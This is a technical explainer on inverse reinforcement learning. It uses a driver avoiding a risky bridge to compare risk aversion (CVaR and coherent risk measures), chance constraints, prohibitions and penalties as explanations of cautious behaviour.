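# Inferring from demonstrations whether avoidance of danger reflects risk aversion, a chance constraint or a prohibition

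## Background: learning from someone who avoids danger

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from how they behave. A program (the learner) watches a demonstrator, who may be a person or another program, and looks for goals or limits that would explain the behaviour. It can then use them to predict what the demonstrator will do, or to do the task itself in places where it has seen no demonstrations. Avoidance of danger is hard to interpret because several different motives lead to the same behaviour.

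Suppose a driver commutes across a river. The short route uses a bridge where accidents sometimes happen, but every morning she takes a long detour. The learner has a month of her trips, and knows the roads, the journey times and how often accidents happen on the bridge. Its task is to infer why she avoids the bridge.

The driver may multiply the harm of an accident by its probability, compare the result with the time saved, and avoid the bridge because she rates accidents as very harmful. She is then risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to her. Or she may be risk-averse, giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, and avoid the bridge even though she rates an accident as only moderately harmful. She may instead follow a chance constraint, taking the quickest route whose accident probability stays below some limit (her tolerance), which the bridge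 exceeds. Or she may treat the bridge as forbidden, however much time it would save. A prohibition can also apply to the accident itself, which rules out every route with any chance of an accident and, taken literally, would stop most drivers from driving at all.

The learner might find out more by watching the driver after a flood than by watching another month of ordinary mornings. Suppose the flood makes the detour much longer but leaves the bridge unchanged. A risk-neutral driver will cross the bridge once the detour is long enough. A risk-averse driver will too, but only at a longer detour if she considers an accident equally bad. A driver with a chance constraint will keep taking the detour because the probability of an accident on the bridge is the same, and so will a driver with a prohibition. Distinguishing these last two requires a change to the bridge itself. For example, if a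 barrier made accidents rare enough, the driver with a chance constraint would cross and the driver with a prohibition would still take the detour.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a small example of this kind. A short path earns 10, a longer one earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer one. A learner can conclude that some point on the short path is prohibited, or that it carries a finite penalty of a little more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, the short path is worth 8.5, which is less than the longer path's 9. Both explanations fit the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, but in a new setting where the longer path earns only 8, a program trained with this penalty takes the short path and one trained with the prohibition does not.

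### States, actions and rewards

Most work on this problem describes the world as a Markov decision process, which has four parts that together make up the environment. In the driver's case, the states record where the car is and whether it has crashed, and the actions are the turns open to her at each junction. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action. For example, driving onto the bridge usually leads to the far bank and occasionally to an accident. The task reward is a number for each state and action, which here could be minus the minutes spent. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on the route she took to get there.

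A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, "turn left before the river" could be part of a driver's policy. A trajectory is the record of one run through the environment, such as last Tuesday's drive. Learners normally see trajectories and must infer the policy from them.

A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. A discount factor between 0 and 1 often shrinks later rewards; at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 all rewards count equally. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard objective as the *expected* return. For the bridge, this means that two policies with the same average return are equally good under this objective, however much their worst outcomes differ, so the standard objective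 is risk-neutral.

### From behaviour to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an environment without its reward, together with a policy or some trajectories, and looks for a reward for which the behaviour is optimal. Rudolf Kalman posed this problem for control systems in 1964, and Ng and Russell extended it to Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

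To show why copying the demonstrator isn't enough, Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has some expert routes to learn from. If it copies the expert's turns, it has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never visited. If it learns that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can use that preference anywhere.

Many rewards fit the same behavior, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy and treat as a key issue for the whole approach. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal, including the one the learner saw. The all-zero reward is easy to rule out by hand, but the bridge example has a less obvious version of the problem. If the driver is risk-neutral, her detours show only that the expected penalty for an accident exceeds the value of the time the bridge would save.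 The learner can infer a lower bound on the accident penalty but no upper bound, because she would drive exactly the same way if the penalty were ten times larger.

Observing more trips of the same kind does not resolve this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with pointing out in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. For a class of demonstrators who randomise somewhat between actions, Cao and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

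A further problem is specific to danger. Most models in this field assume that the demonstrator is risk-neutral, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. Such models can represent a risk attitude only as part of the reward, so they represent a nervous driver who rates accidents as moderately bad as a calm driver who rates them as enormously bad. The two drivers behave alike on the bridge, but they may behave differently on a road with a different mix of small and large dangers.

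### From behaviour to constraints

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner knows the task reward and infers what the demonstrator is avoiding. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example close to the driver's situation. Two bridges lead to a goal, and in the real world a lion sits on the lower one. The simulator has no lion, so a program trained there learns to take the lower bridge, which is quicker. The expert takes the upper one. Because the expert gives up reward to do so, the learner can infer that the lower bridge should be avoided, even though it has no information about the lion. The method is useful because the goal of a task is often easy to write as a reward, while the things to avoid are many and mostly unstated.

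The learner gets its information from the reward that the driver forgoes. It can infer a good deal from her never using the fast bridge, but nothing from her never using a slow road, since she had no reason to use one.

The usual formal setting adds a cost and a budget to the Markov decision process, and requires the expected total cost to stay within the budget. A budget of zero amounts to a prohibition, so the demonstrator never does anything that carries a cost. A positive budget allows some cost on average. If an accident has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and a trip can contain at most one accident, the expected cost is the probability of an accident and the budget is the tolerance of a chance constraint. Anwar and colleagues consider only a budget of zero.

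Constraints are as underdetermined as rewards. Liu and colleagues show one path that any of three different forbidden regions would explain. In the driver's town, the constraint could forbid the bridge, the road leading up to it, or the whole riverside. It could also forbid every road she has never used, which would fit her behaviour perfectly but be useless anywhere else. A common response is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. This is sensible, but it is the learner's assumption, and nothing in the driver's morning trips confirms it.

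The inferred constraint also depends heavily on the assumption that the reward is known. As Liu and colleagues note, various combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, so fixing the reward makes the problem more tractable. But the learner can then mistake an error in the reward for a constraint. For example, if the learner's reward counts only minutes, but the driver takes a detour because she likes the bakery there, the learner will wrongly infer that the bridge she avoided is forbidden.

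### Demonstrators who make mistakes

So far the driver has been perfectly consistent. Real drivers miss turns, and a learner that assumed perfection would have to throw out every explanation after one odd trip. Most fitting methods therefore assume a noisily optimal demonstrator, who picks better actions exponentially more often than worse ones (the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model). In state $s$, the probability of action $a$ is

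$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the demonstrator can expect after taking $a$ in $s$, and the sum runs over all the actions $b$ available there. The number $\beta$, zero or larger, measures how closely she sticks to what is best.

Suppose two safe streets lead from the river to the office, and one is worth 2 points more than the other. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. At $\beta = 1$ the odds in favour of the better street are $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1, so she takes it 88% of the time. At $\beta = 3$ she takes the worse street about once in 400 trips. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that she takes the better street approaches 1.

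Only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards enters the formula. A gap of 2 points at $\beta = 1$ gives the same behaviour as a gap of 1 point at $\beta = 2$. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) can therefore fold $\beta$ into the reward and drop it from the notation. In the bridge example, a careless driver who dreads accidents can look just like a careful driver who mildly dislikes them. To tell them apart, the learner needs to see choices where it already knows how much the rewards differ, such as the one between the two safe streets.

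The model also gives every available action some probability, however small. A prohibition removes the forbidden action and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the forbidden action has a probability of exactly zero. A learner can therefore get some evidence from actions the demonstrator never takes. At $\beta = 1$, a driver who merely finds one street worse by 2 points has a 28% chance of avoiding it on ten trips in a row, while a driver who is forbidden to use it is certain to avoid it. At $\beta = 3$, the 28% rises to about 98%, so ten trips without using the street give the learner almost no evidence of whether it is forbidden or just disliked.

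One technical point matters a great deal for dangerous choices. Scobee and Sastry apply the exponential to whole trajectories: the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ with return $R(\xi)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$. They state this for deterministic environments, where each action has one possible result. The bridge has two. Gammelli and colleagues extend the formula to random environments by multiplying in the transition probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of an accident, the total weight on taking the bridge is then

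$$(1-p)\,e^{\beta R_{\text{safe}}} + p\,e^{\beta R_{\text{accident}}}$$

However terrible the accident, the second term can only shrink towards zero, so the danger removes at most a fraction $p$ of the weight that the bridge would have if it were safe. If the chance of dying is one in a hundred, the bridge loses at most 1% of that weight. The formula describes a driver who behaves as if she could choose to be lucky, and a learner that used it would treat almost any avoidance of rare disasters as improbable. Putting the expected return $Q$ in the exponent, as above, solves the problem, because a bad enough accident can then make the bridge as unattractive as it should be. Liu and colleagues describe the general form of this fix, maximum causal entropy, as the usual basis for inferring constraints in random environments.

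### Two lines of research

Risk attitudes and constraints are both meant to capture something about careful behaviour that an ordinary reward misses, but most researchers who have fit one have not fit the other.

Researchers who study risk attitudes draw on economics and finance, and their natural question is how much a person minds a bad outcome. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, begin with experiments, from Maurice Allais in 1953 to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, in which people facing gambles departed from expected utility theory. They take their mathematical account of risk from finance. Their demonstrators were ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The drivers' styles ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral.

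The work on constraints comes from robotics and control, where researchers naturally ask what a machine must never do. Scobee and Sastry argue that a requirement such as not hitting pedestrians is easier to express as a hard constraint than as a penalty. Much of this work also began in deterministic environments, where researchers had no risk attitude to find, and this probably explains a good part of its separation from the work on risk attitudes. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the kind of risk attitude they study makes no difference to optimal behaviour in a deterministic environment. Every action there has only one possible result, so the same behaviour is best whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Chance constraints also serve no purpose there, because every probability is 0 or 1.

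Recent work still mostly treats inferring constraints and inferring risk attitudes as separate problems. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) requires the unknown constraint to hold with probability 1, and reviews earlier methods for inferring constraints but does not discuss inferring risk attitudes. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) extends the inference from average returns to whole distributions of returns, and discusses earlier risk-aware methods but not inferring constraints. Lazzati and Metelli are a partial exception. They borrow from constraint inference the idea of separating the task reward from whatever else shapes behaviour, and they note that rewards, constraints and risk attitudes are all only partly identifiable from demonstrations. But they too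 fit only one of the candidates, the risk attitude, with the reward given. A method that can fit only one candidate, such as a risk attitude or a prohibition on using the bridge, will use it to explain the driver's detours whatever the real reason for them.

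## Stating the explanations in one notation, and where they coincide

To compare the explanations, a learner has to write each as a choice among the same options. Costs are easier to work with here than rewards, so the driver now wants a low total. Let $\pi$ be a policy and $Z_\pi$ the total cost of a trip under that policy, which is random because accidents are. Let $B$ be the bad event, an accident, and $L$ the loss it causes. The explanations differ in what the driver minimises and in which policies she may choose.

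| Explanation | What she minimises | Policies open to her |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $E[Z_\pi]$ | all |
| Risk attitude | $\rho(Z_\pi)$, where $\rho$ is a coherent risk measure | all |
| Chance constraint | $E[Z_\pi]$ | those with $P_\pi(B) \le \delta$ |
| Prohibition | $E[Z_\pi]$ | those that never reach the forbidden outcome, state or action |
| Penalty | $E[Z_\pi]$, with an accident counted at $M$ instead of $L$ | all |

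In the bridge case, the detour always adds $d = 10$ minutes. The bridge adds nothing unless there is an accident, which happens with probability $p = 0.05$ and is as bad for the driver as losing $L = 100$ minutes. (A real bridge would be far safer, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) A risk-neutral driver would treat the risk of crossing as equivalent to losing $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ minutes, which is less than 10, so she would cross. If the learner knows these numbers and sees the driver take the detour every morning, it needs one of the other explanations.

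### Coherent risk measures and CVaR

A risk measure $\rho$ turns a random cost $Z$ into a single number, $\rho(Z)$. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for such measures in 1999, with finance in mind. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain the axioms by imagining an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit an amount $\rho(Z)$ that is enough to cover the costs the robot might incur.

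- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. A robot car that costs less than another in both sun and rain never needs the larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$. A certain fee of $c$ raises the deposit by $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Changing the currency rescales the deposit and nothing else.
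- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails.

Some popular measures fail these seemingly mild requirements. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of the mean plus the variance. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against about 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimised this measure would choose the second controller because its costs vary less, which violates monotonicity.

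The most widely used coherent measure of risk aversion is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. To define it exactly, one first needs value at risk (VaR), which is a quantile: the smallest cost that $Z$ exceeds with probability at most $u$. CVaR averages these quantiles over the worst outcomes:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le u\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

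Suppose the driver minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. Of every 100 crossings, the worst 20 consist of 5 accidents and 15 uneventful trips, so their average cost is $(5 \times 100 + 15 \times 0)/20 = 25$ minutes. The detour always costs 10, so its CVaR is 10, and she takes it. For any accident probability and any $\alpha$, the crossing is worth

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min(p/\alpha,\, 1) \times L$$

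At $\alpha = 1$ this gives 5 minutes, the risk-neutral value. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it gives 10 minutes and she is indifferent, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ or below it gives 100 minutes, the worst case. So the learner can infer from her detours only that $\alpha$ is at most 0.5.

The exact definition matters when there are only a few possible outcomes. Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, the average of all costs at or above the quantile, which they specify is for continuous distributions. On the bridge, the quantile for $\alpha = 0.2$ is zero, because 95% of crossings cost nothing. The simpler formula would therefore average over all crossings and return 5, so a learner using it would predict that this risk-averse driver crosses.

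Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms. One rules out any benefit from diversification when two costs always rise and fall together, and the other requires equal risk for costs with the same distribution. Every measure that obeys all six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels of $\alpha$. Every coherent measure, including those that violate the two added axioms, is the worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. Under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, the driver values the crossing as if an accident had a probability of 0.25.

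### What a chance constraint limits

With a tolerance of $\delta = 0.01$, the driver cannot take the bridge, because its accident probability is 0.05. She still expects to lose only 5 minutes on average by crossing, and would prefer to cross if the constraint allowed it. But "the probability of an accident" can mean several things, and which meaning is used can change her behaviour.

A chance constraint can limit the probability of an accident on each step or over the whole trip. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) limits each step, so that no action may lead to a dangerous state with a probability above that state's tolerance. Suppose the bridge has five sections, each with an accident probability of 0.01. A limit of 0.01 on each step lets the driver cross, although the probability of an accident somewhere on the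 bridge is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 0.049. A limit of 0.01 on the whole trip would forbid the crossing.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing safety constraints, and calls the whole-trip version a joint chance constraint. This constraint is hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of bad events instead. That limit is at least as strict, because the probability that at least one event occurs is never more than the sum of the events' probabilities (Boole's inequality), which is the expected number. It can also be much too strict. If a road has a 2% chance of a skid that causes five scrapes in a row, the expected number of scrapes is 0.1, but the probability of any scrape is only 0.02. The road satisfies a chance constraint of 0.05 but violates a limit of 0.05 on the expected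 number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that the two constraints are not equivalent. It writes the chance constraint as the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if the robot stays safe for the whole trajectory and 0 if it does not.

The limit can apply to the driver's policy as a whole or to each action separately. If it applies to the whole policy, she can cross with probability 0.2 each morning and otherwise take the detour. Her accident probability is then $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$, exactly her tolerance, and her average cost falls from 10 minutes to 9. McPherson and colleagues' limit applies to each action, so randomising does not help. The statement that a driver with $\delta = 0.01$ always takes the detour therefore assumes that the limit applies to each trip separately.

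The result of a risk measure also depends on whether one applies it to each step or to the whole trip. Suppose a route has two bridges like the first, and an accident on either ends the trip. The probability of an accident is $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, so CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ for the whole trip is 48.75 minutes. The driver could instead work backwards from the second bridge, which has a CVaR of 25 minutes. The first bridge then leads either to an accident, which counts as 100 minutes, or to the second bridge, which counts as 25. The average over the worst fifth of these outcomes is 43.75 minutes. If a detour around both bridges takes 45 minutes, the driver would take it under the first calculation but not under the second.

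Majumdar and Pavone recommend the step-by-step calculation because it is time-consistent, which means that if one plan is less risky than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, it is also less risky today. CVaR of the total does not guarantee this. They accept that the compounded number from the step-by-step calculation is harder to interpret. But a learner has to infer which calculation the demonstrator uses, and people may not be time-consistent.

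### Forbidding an outcome and forbidding a place

A prohibition on accidents is a chance constraint with a tolerance of zero. In this example, it permits the detour only because the detour is assumed to be perfectly safe.

One can also write a prohibition on the bridge as a zero tolerance, with "being on the bridge" as the bad event instead of "having an accident". The mathematics is the same, but the driver needs different information. She has to know which roads could lead to an accident to obey a prohibition on accidents, but she only has to recognise the bridge to obey a prohibition on using it. McPherson and colleagues' notation can express both kinds of prohibition. It gives each dangerous state a tolerance between 0 (never take any action that might lead there) and 1 (no restriction), and it lists forbidden actions separately. These actions need no tolerance because the demonstrator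 always knows which action she is taking, even when she cannot know where it will lead.

A hard limit can also apply to a running total, such as a lorry driver's hours at the wheel each day. Wachi and colleagues prove that such a limit is the same as a limit at each step that shrinks as the driver uses up her hours. A learner that looked only at the current road would see her refuse a route in the evening that she took in the morning, and could not explain this with any fixed list of forbidden places.

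With these definitions, the calculations for the bridge are as follows.

| Explanation | Value of crossing | Value of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5 | 10 | bridge |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 25 | 10 | detour |
| Chance constraint, $\delta = 0.01$ | not allowed, since 0.05 > 0.01 | 10 | detour |
| Accidents forbidden | not allowed, since 0.05 > 0 | 10 | detour |
| Bridge forbidden | not allowed | 10 | detour |
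| Penalty, $M = 500$ | 25 | 10 | detour |

### Risk aversion as a larger penalty

CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ and a penalty of 500 both value the crossing at 25 minutes. This is not a coincidence. When $p$ is at most $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{p}{\alpha} \times L = p \times \frac{L}{\alpha}$$

and the right-hand side is the expected cost for a risk-neutral driver who counts an accident at $L/\alpha$. A driver who minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ therefore behaves exactly like a risk-neutral driver who considers accidents five times as bad. If every crossing also takes some fixed number of minutes, translation invariance adds those minutes to both sides and the equality still holds.

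This matters most when the learner does not know $L$. It then cannot distinguish a loss of 100 with $\alpha = 0.2$ from a loss of 250 with $\alpha = 0.5$, or from a loss of 500 with no risk aversion. Observing more crossings with the same two outcomes does not help, even if their accident probabilities differ, as long as those probabilities are below every candidate $\alpha$.

The equality holds only because there are two outcomes. Suppose that 30% of crossings also hit a 20-minute traffic jam, never on the same trip as an accident. The worst fifth of crossings then contains all the accidents and half the jams, and its average cost is $(5 \times 100 + 15 \times 20)/20 = 40$ minutes. Multiplying every loss by five and taking the ordinary average gives 55. A penalty can still match the 40, but only by multiplying the cost of accidents by 5 and the cost of jams by 2.5, and the second multiplier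 would change if jams became more or less frequent.

Even the most extreme risk aversion is not a prohibition. A driver who considers only the worst case treats the crossing as taking 100 minutes, so the driver would still choose it over any longer detour.

### Chance constraints as limits on a quantile

A chance constraint can also be written as a bound on value at risk (VaR). By the definition of VaR, the probability that the cost $Z$ exceeds $c$ is at most $\delta$ exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(Z) \le c$. On the bridge, the cost is above zero only after an accident, so limiting the probability of an accident to $\delta$ is the same as requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(Z) \le 0$. The crossing violates this constraint at $\delta = 0.01$, where its VaR is 100, and just satisfies it at $\delta = 0.05$, where its VaR is 0.

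A limit on CVaR is stricter than the same limit on VaR. CVaR is the average of the quantiles $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ for $u$ up to $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ is the smallest of these, so CVaR is never below VaR at the same level. A driver who keeps $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta$ at or below $c$ therefore also keeps the probability of a cost above $c$ within $\delta$. The reverse does not hold. At $\delta = 0.05$ the crossing has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 100, so it meets a limit of 50 on VaR but not on CVaR.

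The gap arises because VaR does not depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. Majumdar and Pavone compare a gamble that costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with one that costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a level of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised VaR would accept a 0.2 chance of losing ten billion to lower its VaR by 0.01. CVaR is far lower for the first gamble. They conclude that chance constraints suit events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but not settings with a range of costs. A learner that attributes to a driver a chance constraint on "any accident" therefore assumes that she counts a scratched door and a fatal crash equally towards the limit, and that within the limit she distinguishes them only by their effect on her expected cost.

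For an event that either happens or doesn't, a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a chance constraint. If an accident has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the CVaR is $p/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, where $p$ is the probability of an accident. Keeping the CVaR at or below some $c < 1$ therefore means keeping $p$ at or below $c\alpha$. For example, a limit of 0.05 on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.01$. Observing accidents alone cannot distinguish the two. Drivers who minimise CVaR do differ from drivers who limit it, because only those who minimise it will accept danger above a fixed limit when doing so saves enough time.

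VaR also fails the subadditivity axiom. If two independent losses each occur with probability 0.04, each is within a tolerance of 0.05 and has a VaR of zero. The probability that at least one occurs is $1 - 0.96^2$, or about 0.078, which exceeds the tolerance, so their sum has a positive VaR. A driver with this tolerance would cross two such bridges on separate trips but refuse a trip that used both. If she counted each crossing as its own trip, she would accept both. An observer who didn't know how she divides her driving into trips could easily infer the wrong tolerance.

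CVaR does not have this problem. At a level of 0.05, each loss alone has a CVaR of 0.8 times its size, and the two together have a CVaR of about 1.03 times that size, which is below the sum of 1.6. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR is coherent in general, and *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) contrasts this result with VaR's failure. The difference has affected banking regulation. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines so that banks would assess market risk by CVaR instead of VaR.

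### When nothing is random

In an environment without randomness, the cost of a policy is a fixed number $c$. Positive homogeneity with $\lambda = 0$ gives $\rho(0) = 0$, and translation invariance then gives

$$\rho(c) = \rho(0 + c) = \rho(0) + c = c$$

When each route's cost is certain, every coherent risk measure returns that cost, so the most timid driver and the calmest one rank all routes identically. This also holds for the risk attitudes that Lazzati and Metelli study.

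When outcomes are certain, risk aversion cannot explain why someone knowingly takes a worse route. In Liu and colleagues' example, the demonstrator chooses a path with a certain reward of 9 over one with a certain reward of 10, and no coherent risk measure can explain that choice. Demonstrations from such environments contain no evidence about risk attitudes, however many there are.

However, the argument is about what the demonstrator believes. If she thinks the planks on a sound bridge might give way, she faces a gamble, even if the learner's model of the environment has no randomness.

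### Constraints as penalties

A standard technique in optimisation replaces a constraint by a charge for using it up. The charge per unit is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. For a driver whose policy as a whole must keep the probability of an accident within $\delta$, the technique replaces the constrained problem by the problem of minimising

$$E[Z_\pi] + \lambda\,\big(P_\pi(B) - \delta\big)$$

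The term $\lambda P_\pi(B)$ is the expected value of an extra penalty $\lambda$ on each accident, and $\lambda\delta$ is a constant that does not affect her choice. So with the right $\lambda$, a constrained driver might behave just like a driver with a penalty of $M = L + \lambda$.

In the bridge case, a multiplier gives the same minimum cost as the constraint but does not single out the same policy. Let $q$ be the probability that the driver crosses on a given morning, and let her tolerance be 0.01. As before, the best permitted policy is $q = 0.2$, with an average cost of 9 minutes. With a multiplier, crossing costs $5 + 0.05\lambda$ and the detour costs 10. She always crosses if $\lambda$ is below 100 and never crosses if it is above 100. At exactly 100 the two costs are equal, so every value of $q$ is optimal. The minimum of the expression above is then $10 - 100 \times 0.01 = 9$, the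 same as the constrained optimum.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the two optimal values agree whenever rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The optimal policies can still differ. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every solution of the constrained problem is also optimal for the problem with the best multiplier, and show that the reverse can fail. At $\lambda = 100$, it is optimal for the driver to cross one morning in five, but it is also optimal for her to cross every day, which exceeds her limit fivefold.

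Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a region between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. If the weights on both outer regions are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle and less than the required third in at least one outer region. If one weight is larger than 1 and larger than the other, it stays in that region forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy is optimal, including those that violate the constraints. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief that one can always fold a constraint into a fixed reward the "scalarization fallacy". The belief is false because an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, while a constrained one may have none. In practice,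 when they trained a simulated walker with a limit on its height, a standard method swung between walking normally and lying on the ground.

A penalty does reproduce the constrained behaviour in two situations. The first is when the problem with the multiplier has only one optimal policy, which must then also solve the constrained problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves an exact equivalence under Slater's condition when the objective includes a strictly convex term, which makes the optimum unique. An entropy term, which rewards randomness and makes the demonstrator noisily optimal, has this effect. For example, if the driver is noisily optimal with $\beta = 1$ per minute, an extra accident penalty of about 128 makes crossing 1.39 minutes worse than the detour. The odds against crossing are then $e^{1.39}$, or 4 to 1, so she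 crosses one morning in five, exactly as a noisily optimal driver with a tolerance of 0.01 would. So under the model of behaviour that most fitting methods assume, a chance constraint on the whole policy and a penalty can be impossible to tell apart in a single environment.

In the second case, the constraint is so strict that randomising has no use. A driver who may never cross, because of a prohibition or because her tolerance applies to every trip, always takes the detour. So does a perfectly consistent driver with any penalty above $d/p = 200$, such as the 500 in the table. To match a prohibition on the bridge itself, an extra penalty of anything over 5 minutes for driving onto it is enough. The penalty does have to be large enough, and *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) warns that with too small a multiplier an agent may still choose actions that violate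 the constraint. If the driver is noisily optimal, no finite penalty matches a prohibition, because she would still cross occasionally.

Zero tolerance also causes a problem for the general theory. Slater's condition requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and a prohibition on accidents rules this out because no policy can have an accident probability below zero. If no policy satisfies the constraint at all, no multiplier solves the problem. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which an agent was given the impossible constraint of never touching the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed.

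A penalty that agrees with a constraint in one environment need not agree with it in another because, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, the right multiplier depends on the transition probabilities. For example, the threshold of 200 minutes is the length of the detour divided by the accident probability on this bridge.

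## Fitting a risk attitude

A learner that assumes the driver minimises a coherent risk measure still has to find out which one. It could assume CVaR and fit $\alpha$, but her attitude may not match CVaR or any other named measure. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) showed how to search the whole class of coherent risk measures at once. To their knowledge, nobody had tried to infer risk attitudes from demonstrations under such general models before. Singh and colleagues, largely the same group, later extended the method to longer plans and tested it in a more realistic driving simulator. They preferred coherent risk measures to expected utility theory partly because Matthew Rabin had proved that, under expected utility theory, a little risk aversion over moderate costs implies an unrealistic amount over large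 ones.

### A risk attitude as a set of distributions

The method relies on the representation theorem of Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath. Suppose a cost $Z$ can take finitely many values $Z(1), \dots, Z(n)$. Then $\rho$ obeys the four axioms of coherence exactly when there is a closed, convex set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q(i)\,Z(i)$$

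for every $Z$. The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the risk envelope. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the envelope also belongs to it.

Crossing the bridge has two possible outcomes, so a distribution over them is given by the probability of an accident, and the envelope is an interval. For a risk-neutral driver, the envelope contains only the true probability, 0.05. For a driver who considers only the worst case, it runs from 0 to 1. Under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, the probability of any outcome can grow by a factor of up to $1/\alpha = 5$, so the envelope runs from 0 to 0.25. The worst probability in that interval for a driver who crosses is 0.25, which gives the 25 minutes calculated earlier.

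The easier half of the theorem is that a worst case over distributions obeys the axioms. For subadditivity, the distribution that is worst for $Z + Z'$ cannot give $Z$ a higher expected value than $Z$'s own worst distribution does, and the same holds for $Z'$, so the risk of the sum is at most the sum of the risks. The harder half is that every coherent risk measure has this form. This makes the learner's task manageable, because it can search for a set of distributions instead of searching through formulas.

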